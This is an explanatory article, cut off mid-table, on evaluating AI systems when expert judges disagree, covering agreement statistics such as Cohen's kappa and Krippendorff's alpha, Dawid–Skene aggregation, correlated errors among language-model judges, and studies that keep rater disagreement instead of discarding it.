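# Evaluating AI where expert judges disagree and no ground truth exists

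## Background: tasks without a right answer, and how agreement between judges is measured

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring how well it performs a task. When the task is to write a program, an engineer can run the program against a set of tests and count the passes, and anyone who repeats the process gets the same count. A research proposal can't be tested this way. Suppose three experienced scientists read one and score it 8, 6 and 3 out of ten. Each can give reasons, but they have no test that would show whose score is correct.

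The program has a ground truth, meaning an answer that does not depend on the judges' opinions and that anyone can use to mark an output right or wrong. In a checkable task, the result can be marked by a reliable procedure, such as a test suite or a proof checker (software that confirms each step of a mathematical proof). In a judged task, people or models have to use judgement to rate the result. Researchers often call these tasks "verifiable" and "unverifiable" respectively. A rater, or judge, is whoever does the scoring, and in AI evaluation it is often another language model.

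A task can move between the two kinds. Reading through code for mistakes is slow and fallible, but the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can check a new solution quickly once someone has written test cases with ample coverage. The effort of judging then goes into writing the tests, which can still miss a fault.

### Four meanings of "no ground truth"

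People say that a task has no ground truth in at least four situations, and these call for different remedies.

A question may have a right answer that nobody knows. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed a study in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or definitely absent. The two doctors chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, or 43%. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 of these patients as certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist classed only 44 that way. Each patient either had the disease or did not, so the doctors disagreed about a fact that they could not settle from the records.

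A right answer may also exist but not be known until long after the evaluation. Wei gives the example of a novel diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. In other cases, the answer could be found now, but finding it would take too much work. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, so an evaluator with a thousand essays to score will probably check a few claims and judge the rest by impression.

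Finally, there may be no single truth to find. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts rated an AI system's conversational replies and was unanimous on only about half of them. The experts disagreed about tone, length, how to read the user's emotional state, and whether a reply should offer advice at all. More investigation would not obviously settle whether a sad person should receive advice or sympathy. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) similarly treats disagreement among experts in general as "part of the phenomenon we want to understand".

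The research proposal from the opening example can involve all four. Perhaps nobody knows whether its central hypothesis is true. It will become clear in three years whether the experiment works. A thorough search could establish whether someone has already done it, but would take a week of reading. There may be no single answer to whether the question deserves the money. A reader can't tell from the scores of 8, 6 and 3 which of these the scientists disagree about, and this is the main difficulty in interpreting any split panel.

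Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, has put part of this distinction into mathematics. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. The entropy H(Y) is the amount of uncertainty about the output, in bits, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

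If the target is equally likely to be any of four texts, the uncertainty is two bits. A prompt that rules out two of the four removes one bit, and R* is 0.5. No model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size or design, because processing a prompt cannot add information that the prompt lacks. ("Reliability" in this formula concerns how far outputs can match a target. The reliability of ratings, which comes up below, is a separate matter.)

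Majumdar then splits the shortfall into two parts, 1 − R* = δr + δu. The resolvable part, δr, comes from information that exists and that someone could supply, such as a missing codebase or a client's preferred style. The subjective part, δu, comes from information that has no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or on taste. In the four-text example, if the two remaining texts differ only in British and American spelling, asking the client removes the last bit. If they differ in which ending is more moving, nobody can remove it by asking for more facts. The split gives three classes of task:

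| Class | Shortfall | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | none | formal proofs, arithmetic, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | resolvable only | factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | some subjective part | creative writing, open-ended advice |

The "ideally verifiable" category includes truths that are unknown, late or expensive to obtain, since enough information would settle them. This is correct in principle but gives little help to someone who must score the work before that information is available. The table is also hard to apply, because placing a task in it requires knowing why the task's acceptable outputs vary, and conflicting ratings alone don't show whether the conflict is resolvable or subjective.

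Majumdar offers some evidence from public benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models' scores had bunched together, the best scores were nearly perfect, but on most writing benchmarks the scores had bunched well below the maximum. If subjectivity permanently kept scores below the maximum, it would produce this pattern, but so would careless raters or a poor scoring scheme.

When a task allows several legitimate outputs, a model's score against a single reference answer depends partly on which answer the evaluators happened to choose. Majumdar uses the framework to prove that if evaluators score a set of models by exact match against references drawn at random from the legitimate answers, then repeat the scoring with a new draw, the correlation between the two sets of scores is below one. A leaderboard that averages such tasks with arithmetic and coding can look stable because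 the arithmetic and coding scores are stable, even when the order of the models on the other tasks is largely noise.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same items agree. Validity is the extent to which ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, just as a kitchen scale that always reads 500 grams too high gives consistent but wrong weights.

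Judges can share an error in the same way. If two reviewers each approve the 30 proposals out of 100 that come from famous laboratories and reject the rest, they agree on every case. But if fame is unrelated to which projects succeed, their verdicts predict success no better than a lottery.

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be on average, but high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Suppose two raters answer yes or no on 100 cases that each have a right answer, and they agree on 80. Exactly one rater is right in each of the 20 disagreements, while both may be right or both wrong in each of the 80 agreements. The raters have therefore given between 20 and 180 correct answers out of 200, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

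How people define a checkable task therefore matters. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on, and the first is "Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are". Truth and agreement coincide in sudoku, but they can differ for research proposals, because a field may agree on a standard that later results overturn.

Disagreement between two judges does not show which one is wrong. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) is a small evaluation of how language models handle questions that their material only partly covers. A language model acted as judge, and the author checked it by labelling samples of 30 answer parts without seeing its verdicts. In the second sample, the author and the model judge agreed on 18 of the 30 parts. After rereading the other twelve, the author attributed five disagreements to human mistakes and three to clear misses by the model judge,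 and considered four borderline. Treating the human labels as ground truth would have counted all twelve as the model judge's errors.

### Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement does not account for raters agreeing by chance. Two people who toss coins to decide between "fund" and "reject" will agree half the time. If each rejects 90% of proposals at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

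The statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960 that remains the most familiar measure of agreement. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. Cohen estimated chance agreement by calculating how often two raters would agree if they chose independently, with each rater using each category as often as they actually did.

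Suppose experts A and B each sort the same 100 proposals.

| | B: fund | B: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fund | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: reject | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two judges both fund 20 of the 100 cases and both reject 60, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each judge funds 30% and rejects 70%, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

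Now let the same experts sort a weaker batch, in which each of them finds only 15 proposals worth funding.

| | B: fund | B: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fund | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A: reject | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They again agree on 80 cases. Chance agreement rises to 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, so kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.22.

### The prevalence problem

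Kappa fell from 0.52 to 0.22 with no change in percentage agreement because it depends on how common each category is. This is the prevalence problem, which Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) treated as one of two paradoxes in *High agreement but low Kappa*. In the other, at the same percentage agreement, raters who differ more in how often they say yes can have a higher kappa than raters who differ less, because this difference lowers the agreement expected by chance.

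Extreme cases of high agreement with low kappa occur in ordinary research. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa (in a version for several raters) was 0.027. On five other items all the ratings were identical, so the researchers could not estimate kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario with high agreement and a kappa below zero. This would also happen if A and B both rejected 90 proposals and each funded five that the other rejected. They would agree on 90% of cases, and kappa would be −0.05.

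Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. In the weaker batch, at least one of A and B wanted to fund 25 proposals, but both wanted to fund only five of those. In the earlier batch, both wanted to fund 20 out of 40. If the purpose is to find the few proposals worth funding, the experts did agree less the second time, and the 80% figure obscures this because it includes many easy rejections. Critics reply that the chance correction is dubious. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports the statistician Gwet's objection that the observed category frequencies are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. Experts may reject most proposals because most are bad, in which case little of their agreement is due to chance.

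Comparing kappas from different studies is a more serious problem. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* explains that kappa depends on the proportion of cases that truly belong in each category. If two raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases whatever the proportion of positives. Their kappa is 0.64 when half of the cases are truly positive, but 0.25 when one in twenty is. A higher kappa in one field than in another therefore does not by itself show that the first field has better judges.

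Kappa also depends on the number of categories. In the last round of checks in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the author and one model judge agreed on 20 of 30 parts, or 67%, with a kappa of 0.52. The first table above has the same kappa with 80% agreement. Chance agreement was lower in the paper, at roughly 0.31, because the author was sorting answers into more than two kinds of verdict. The sample of 30 parts is small, and by the usual approximation the data are compatible with a kappa from about 0.28 to 0.76.

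Researchers often translate kappa into words, and here they rely on convention. Landis and Koch supplied the most popular set of labels, under which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the two neurologists. Others have drawn up their own. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints a variant by Altman, and *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter one by McHugh, who worried about the cost of errors in clinical laboratories. Applied to three of the values above, the schemes give:

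| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | fair | fair | minimal |
| 0.52 | moderate | moderate | weak |
| 0.64 | substantial | good | moderate |

Readers therefore learn very little from "moderate agreement" unless the writer also gives the scheme, the kappa and preferably the whole table of counts.

### Ordered categories, larger panels and numerical scores

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad, which is unreasonable when the categories have an order. "Certain" against "probable" is a smaller disagreement than "certain" against "definitely not". In 1968 Cohen introduced a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses (Banerjee 1999, *Beyond kappa*). The analyst chooses the weights, and the choice has large effects. The neurologists' diagnoses of the 149 Winnipeg patients give a plain kappa of 0.21. The same diagnoses give 0.38 if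 the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the two classes, and 0.52 if it grows with the square of the distance, which is also common practice.

The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed Krippendorff's alpha for coding texts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with unordered categories, ranks or numerical scores. It can also be calculated when ratings are missing, so it suits projects in which each rater sees only some of the items. Social scientists commonly follow the convention of relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

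For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. It has several versions, which can give very different values for the same ratings. Suppose one judge always scores two points below another, so that both rank the items identically. A version that measures consistency ignores the two-point difference, while one that measures absolute agreement counts it as error. Consistency is enough when the same judges score every entry, because the difference then affects all entries equally. Absolute agreement matters when different entries go to different judges, because the difference can then change how the entries rank.

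Averaging scores over several raters raises the intraclass correlation. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, three raters scored AI answers to questions about recovery from spinal surgery. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.52 for a single rater and 0.77 for the average of all three. For relevance it was 0.15 and 0.35, so even the averaged scores reflected the raters more than the answers. These gains follow a standard formula in which the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the single-rater correlation. As raters are added, the reliability approaches 1 and the average rating approaches the panel consensus, which is the rating that a very large panel of the same kind of judges would give. Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share. In smaller panels, noise in the ratings also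 sets an agreement ceiling, which is the highest score a model can expect when evaluators mark it against those ratings.

### The gap between checkable and judged tasks

The gap is the difference between AI performance on checkable tasks and on judged tasks. People watch this gap because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn higher rewards more likely. Where a program can compute the reward, feedback is cheap and consistent, and *Where and What to Reward* (2026) credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method applies only where someone can objectively verify the output. For subjective work, developers still depend on human preferences, which are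 noisier and expensive to collect. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), similarly called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what such training can automate. If they are right, rapid gains in mathematics and programming may be weak evidence of how soon AI will choose research directions well.

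Verifiability is a plausible explanation for AI systems' uneven abilities, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of AI systems at work from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It looked for simple, measurable properties of tasks that would account for the unevenness, and found little or no support for any of the candidates. It attributed this mostly to the limits of the data and method, so the result is weak evidence against verifiability as the cause. METR has since added judged tasks to its measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models remained weaker on these tasks than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

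If a model passes 90% of its tests and earns 7 out of 10 from a panel, the two scores are in different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap. An evaluator needs a common baseline, such as the performance of human experts on both kinds of task. The evaluator must also decide what the panel's 7 represents when its members gave 9, 8 and 4.

Researchers have taken four main views of that decision. Some treat disagreement as error around a right answer, and so would use more or better raters. Others think disagreement carries information about the work or its audience, and that an evaluation should preserve it. A third group does not look for a right answer, and instead tests whether a model does as well as a human expert would by the same judges' standards. A fourth would rely less on judgement, and score work by a rubric (a written list of criteria) or wait for later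 outcomes.

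## The view that disagreement is error around a right answer

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue in *Noise* that much disagreement among experts is error. They imagine two doctors in the same city who diagnose identical patients differently, and two judges in the same courthouse who sentence the same crime differently. They call this noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same.

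If identical patients receive conflicting diagnoses, at least one diagnosis is wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. The patient who received it did so only because of which doctor was free that day. *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Kahneman on three physicians who judge one case differently, which he calls "an indication that something is wrong with the system". An extract from the book, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, on Maria Shriver's website, lists skin cancer, tuberculosis, pneumonia and depression among the conditions on which doctors differ, and says that even X-ray readings are noisy.

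Organisations tend to underestimate noise. In one study, insurance underwriters' premiums varied five times as much as executives expected, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman explains that people can recognise bias in a single decision but can see noise only across many. When only one expert grades each output in an AI evaluation, the noise therefore goes unseen, because there is no second grade to compare with the first.

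Averaging out noise also reduces squared error, wherever the right answer lies. If the proposal that three scientists scored 8, 6 and 3 has a true merit of 6, the squared errors of their scores are 4, 0 and 9, which average 4.33, while the mean score of 5.67 has a squared error of only 0.11. If the true merit is 9, every scientist scored too low, but the mean still has a squared error of 11.11 against an average of 15.33. The improvement in both cases is 4.22, the variance of the three scores, so an evaluator can obtain it without knowing the true merit. The mean may still be less accurate than the best of the three scientists, but the evaluator doesn't know who that is.

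This argument assumes that the proposal has a true merit from which the scores can differ. Kahneman accepts that diversity of opinion is often desirable (Social Science Space, *Daniel Kahneman on Noise*, 2021). His main target is variation in systems meant to produce uniform judgements. Anyone who treats disagreement as noise must therefore first show that the judges ought to agree.

### Averaging more raters

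The simplest remedy is to average the ratings of more people. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula given earlier for the reliability of an average of k raters, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), in 1910, and it is called the Spearman–Brown formula. If the scores are scaled so that their total variance is 1, a share r comes from differences between the items and the remaining 1 − r comes from the raters. Averaging leaves the items' share unchanged and divides the raters' share by k, so the reliability is r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges to the formula.

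| Correlation between two raters | 3 raters | 8 raters | 16 raters | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 48 |
| 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 9 |

All three rows occur in practice. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing by AI models, takes its target from 11,075 drawings that people had rated for creativity. Two people's ratings of the same drawing correlated at 0.39, and the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had reliabilities of about 0.49 to 0.55.

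The top row is close to the result in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where the scores of 16 experts had an average pairwise correlation of 0.158, but a model judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average of all 16. By the formula, that average has a reliability of roughly 0.75, which makes it a far less noisy target than any one expert's scores, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that the model was a better judge than the experts.

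The formula assumes that each new rater is as reliable as the existing ones and correlates with them to the same degree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to five model judges from different providers and treats the result as an upper bound because those judges are not interchangeable. Cost also limits how many raters can be added, since few evaluators can pay 48 specialists to read each research proposal.

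### Adjudication

Averaging gives a careless score the same weight as a careful one. In adjudication, raters first score the items alone, then discuss the cases where they differ, and either agree on an answer or leave the decision to a senior person. This works well when someone has overlooked a fact, since a colleague can point it out. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, one person did a version of this by rereading twelve disputed labels, and found five human mistakes.

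Discussion also makes the raters' judgments less independent. If a confident colleague wins over two doubters, the final record shows three votes for what was one person's opinion. The evaluation in *EduPanel* (2026) had a related problem. Twelve experts scored twelve teaching videos without seeing an AI judge's scores, then saw those scores and could revise their own. A researcher set the final standard after reviewing the blind scores, the experts' discussion and the AI's comments. Because the AI had influenced the standard used to judge it, the researchers also compared it with an average of the blind scores, which they had kept, leaving out the highest and lowest for each item.

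Discussion can't supply information that the raters lack. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from an imperfect labelling process, and inherent uncertainty comes from limited evidence. Better training, more raters or a better labelling tool can reduce annotation uncertainty. But if a photograph does not show whether a mole is cancerous, a panel cannot find out by discussing it.

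A doctor could then take a tissue sample, but this may not end the disagreement either. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that examining tissue under a microscope (histopathology) is the gold standard in dermatology, yet reaches only moderate agreement. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, equates what AI researchers call ground truth with medicine's "reference standard", the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition, which can still be wrong.

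### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

Evaluators who want to give more weight to better raters can estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* while working on errors in patient records. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate each rater's error rates, and then uses those estimates to improve the guess.

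Suppose raters A, B and C each say whether ten proposals contain a serious flaw.

| Proposals | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4–6 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 7–9 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | yes | no | no | no |

1. *Guess the labels.* By majority vote, proposals 1 to 6 are flawed and 7 to 10 are sound.
2. *Estimate the error rates.* A caught all six flawed proposals, while B and C each missed three, or 50%. On the four sound ones, B and C raised no false alarms and A raised one, or 25%.
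3. *Re-estimate the labels.* For proposal 10, multiply the share of proposals in each class by the probability of each rater's answer. If it is flawed, the product is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If it is sound, the product is 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10. The probability of a flaw is therefore 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%. The other nine labels stay as they were.
4. *Repeat.* Proposal 10 now counts as 0.6 of a flawed proposal and 0.4 of a sound one. A's false-alarm rate falls to 12%, and the miss rates of B and C rise to 55%. The probability of a flaw rises to 83%, then to 93% and 97%, and approaches 100%.

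The method overrules the majority because A rarely raises a false alarm, while B and C miss about half of all flaws, so their two "no" votes are weak evidence. The near-certainty about proposal 10 may be overstated, since it rests on ten cases and a single possible false alarm. With more than two categories, each rater gets a confusion matrix, a table showing how often they give each answer for each true category.

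The Dawid–Skene method can find real errors. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to an AI model that labels microscope slides of human tissue several times, from different views. The algorithm identified the model's main confusions, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle, without using the true labels. The researchers knew those labels, so they could confirm the result. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), Dawid–Skene does better than majority voting when raters have different patterns of error.

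### Scoring a model against uncertain labels

All of these remedies can end in a single "correct" label, which evaluators then treat as certain. Stutz and colleagues examined how this affects a model's score. Their AI models classified photographs into 419 skin conditions, and dermatologists had supplied ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Earlier evaluations gave each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, then added the weights for each condition and treated the one with the highest total as the truth.

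Stutz and colleagues instead used statistical models to draw 1,000 plausible sets of weights for the conditions in each case, based on the dermatologists' lists. The top condition can vary between draws, so a model's accuracy becomes a range. In one case, six dermatologists divided mainly between hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One AI model's three suggestions left out melanoma and included the top condition in 70% of draws. Another model's suggestions included both conditions, and the top condition was among them in every draw. The two models would have scored the same if hemangioma had been the only answer counted as correct.

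The top diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. Accuracy over the whole test set varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and scoring against single labels typically overstated accuracy. When the researchers required a model's suggestions to match the full set of leading diagnoses, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed.

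The size of these effects depends on how far the analyst trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels. Their two statistical models also gave different results on individual cases. For the first AI model in the example above, the other statistical model gave 52% instead of 70%.

### When raters share a mistake

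The weakest point of treating disagreement as error is the assumption that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Dawid–Skene makes this assumption, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, and Stutz and colleagues make a similar one, which they call a simplification.

In a second version of the example, B and C trained together and overlook the same kind of flaw. They give identical verdicts on all ten proposals, and A correctly reports three flaws that both of them miss. The majority vote matches B and C every time, so step 2 scores them as perfect and counts A's three discoveries as false alarms. Step 3 then assigns those three proposals a 100% probability of being sound, and further rounds don't change any of these results.

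Panels of AI judges also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the effective number of independent judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Combining the models' answers with Dawid–Skene gave 70.7% accuracy, slightly below the 72.0% from a simple majority vote.

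Some of those errors may be legitimate minority readings, since the reference was a majority opinion. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges even on RewardBench, a set of paired AI responses with fixed correct choices.

Newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing frontier models from different companies barely helped, because they shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

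Ratings alone don't show whether raters agree because they recognize real quality or because they make the same mistakes. If nine raters' scores correlate at 0.39, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.85 in either case. If the correlation comes from shared mistakes, the average is a precise measure of those mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) presents one of several methods that allow for dependence between judges, but the gains from such methods are uncertain. When Kohli weighted judges by the correlations between their errors, accuracy improved on RewardBench but fell below majority vote on another dataset.

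Ratings of classroom teaching show how expert labels can hide a model's faults. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 language models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in the United States. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The researchers also had an estimate of how much more or less each teacher's pupils had learned over the year than their earlier results predicted.

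The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the experts'. Models that came closer to the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the classes that learned more, and in many cases they were worse. An evaluation based only on the expert ratings would have ranked those models higher. When Hardy and Kim kept only the lessons on which three models all agreed, the ratings often matched learning less well. The learning estimates are noisy, and the models read transcripts of lessons that the experts had watched, so the study doesn't establish exactly how far the models' judgement was at fault. But it is a clear case of agreement rising while the link to the intended outcome weakened.

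### Mixing in items with known answers

Defenders of the error view could reply that evaluators can detect shared mistakes by mixing in some items whose answers they already know. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for this purpose, and judging by Kohli's figures, that could be enough. A hundred known-answer items would produce about 32 unanimous verdicts, about three of them wrong, whereas independent judges would almost never produce even one such error.

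Known answers can also set the statistical model's starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to initialize Dawid–Skene before applying it to two AI classifiers. The algorithm then starts from measured errors instead of a majority vote, a change that would have helped rater A. But if the human labels contain a shared mistake, the algorithm starts from that mistake too.

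Detecting shared errors is easier than correcting for them. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose among several voting methods on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy, and the procedure selected plain majority voting every time. The evaluators learned from the labelled examples how far to trust the panel, but they did not find a better way to count its votes.

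The known items must also resemble the ones in question. Judges who do well on easy cases with settled answers may still share a blind spot on hard ones. For research proposals, an evaluator could use old proposals whose results are now known, as long as the judges don't recognise them. An evaluator could also plant errors. *EduPanel* replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones to see whether the experts would notice. Planting a statistical mistake in a proposal would similarly test whether reviewers catch such mistakes. But no planted item can test whether reviewers are right about which research questions deserve funding, unless there is a right answer to that as well.

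## The view that disagreement is information to be kept

Other researchers think a question such as which research deserves funding can have several good answers. In their view, competent people can disagree for that reason, and an evaluator who reduces their ratings to a single label discards data.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made this case from work on medical text. They asked people how a sentence related two highlighted terms. One sentence said that gadolinium agents used for patients with severe kidney failure "show signs of" the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some people chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell which of the two it expressed. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". The disagreement showed which sentence was unclear, and a majority label would have hidden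 this.

Stricter instructions can also hide disagreement. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographical relations never change. Under that rule, annotators had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the nation's capital to escape the chaos there as placing her in the capital. Aroyo and Welty found that such rules reduce disagreement without improving quality. In the terms used earlier, these rules raise reliability but leave validity unchanged or lower it.

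In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the conflicting views cannot all hold. Plank reserves "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. The case for keeping disagreement does not depend on Aroyo and Welty's stronger claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Someone can believe that a patient either has cancer or does not, and still think there are several good ways to break the news.

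Most evaluators still discard the individual ratings. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and used the term "consensus trap" for the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise. Raters of argument quality usually reach only moderate agreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found 103 datasets in that field, and only 24 included individual ratings.

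### Scoring a model against a split panel

Suppose 60% of a large panel of experts would fund a proposal and 40% would reject it. Model A always gives the majority answer and puts a 99% probability on "fund". Model B reproduces the panel's split in its probabilities.

Accuracy gives B no credit for the probability it assigns to the minority answer. If evaluators compare each model's most probable answer with the majority label, both models score 100%. If B instead samples its answers in proportion to its probabilities, it matches the majority label only 60% of the time. Those sampled answers would match a randomly chosen expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while A's answers would match 60% of the time.

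Cross-entropy is one of several scores that Plank lists for comparing a model with the whole distribution of ratings. It is

H(p, q) = − Σ p(i) log₂ q(i),

where p(i) is the share of experts who gave answer i and q(i) is the probability that the model assigned to it. Lower is better.

| Model's probabilities (fund / reject) | Accuracy of the top answer | Cross-entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% (model A) | 100% | 2.67 |
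| 80% / 20% | 100% | 1.12 |
| 60% / 40% (model B) | 100% | 0.97 |
| 50% / 50% | no top answer | 1.00 |

Nearly all of A's penalty comes from the 40% of experts whose answer it gave almost no probability. If A had given "reject" a probability of zero, its cross-entropy would be infinite. Even a perfect match scores 0.97, the entropy of the panel's split. Subtracting that entropy from a model's cross-entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for B. The 80/20 model favors the majority's answer but scores worse than a 50/50 model because it overstates the majority's size.

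These scores apply to models that predict ratings, such as model judges. A model that writes proposals isn't predicting how judges will disagree, but evaluators can still report the spread of the ratings its proposals receive. Ratings of 6, 6 and 6 have the same mean as ratings of 10, 7 and 1, and a funder looking for bold ideas might prefer the second set. To rank the models, someone would still have to choose a rule, such as averaging, for weighing enthusiasm against rejection.

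### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

The most detailed recent evidence for this view comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They wrote messages like those people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rubric. Each then independently rated every response for eight factors on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it.

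The three raters agreed very little. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how well the response handled boundaries and disclaimers, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging all three raters' scores raised these figures only to 0.223 and 0.556. Ratings were furthest apart on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and closest on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

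In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical framework.

| Psychiatrist | Framework | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
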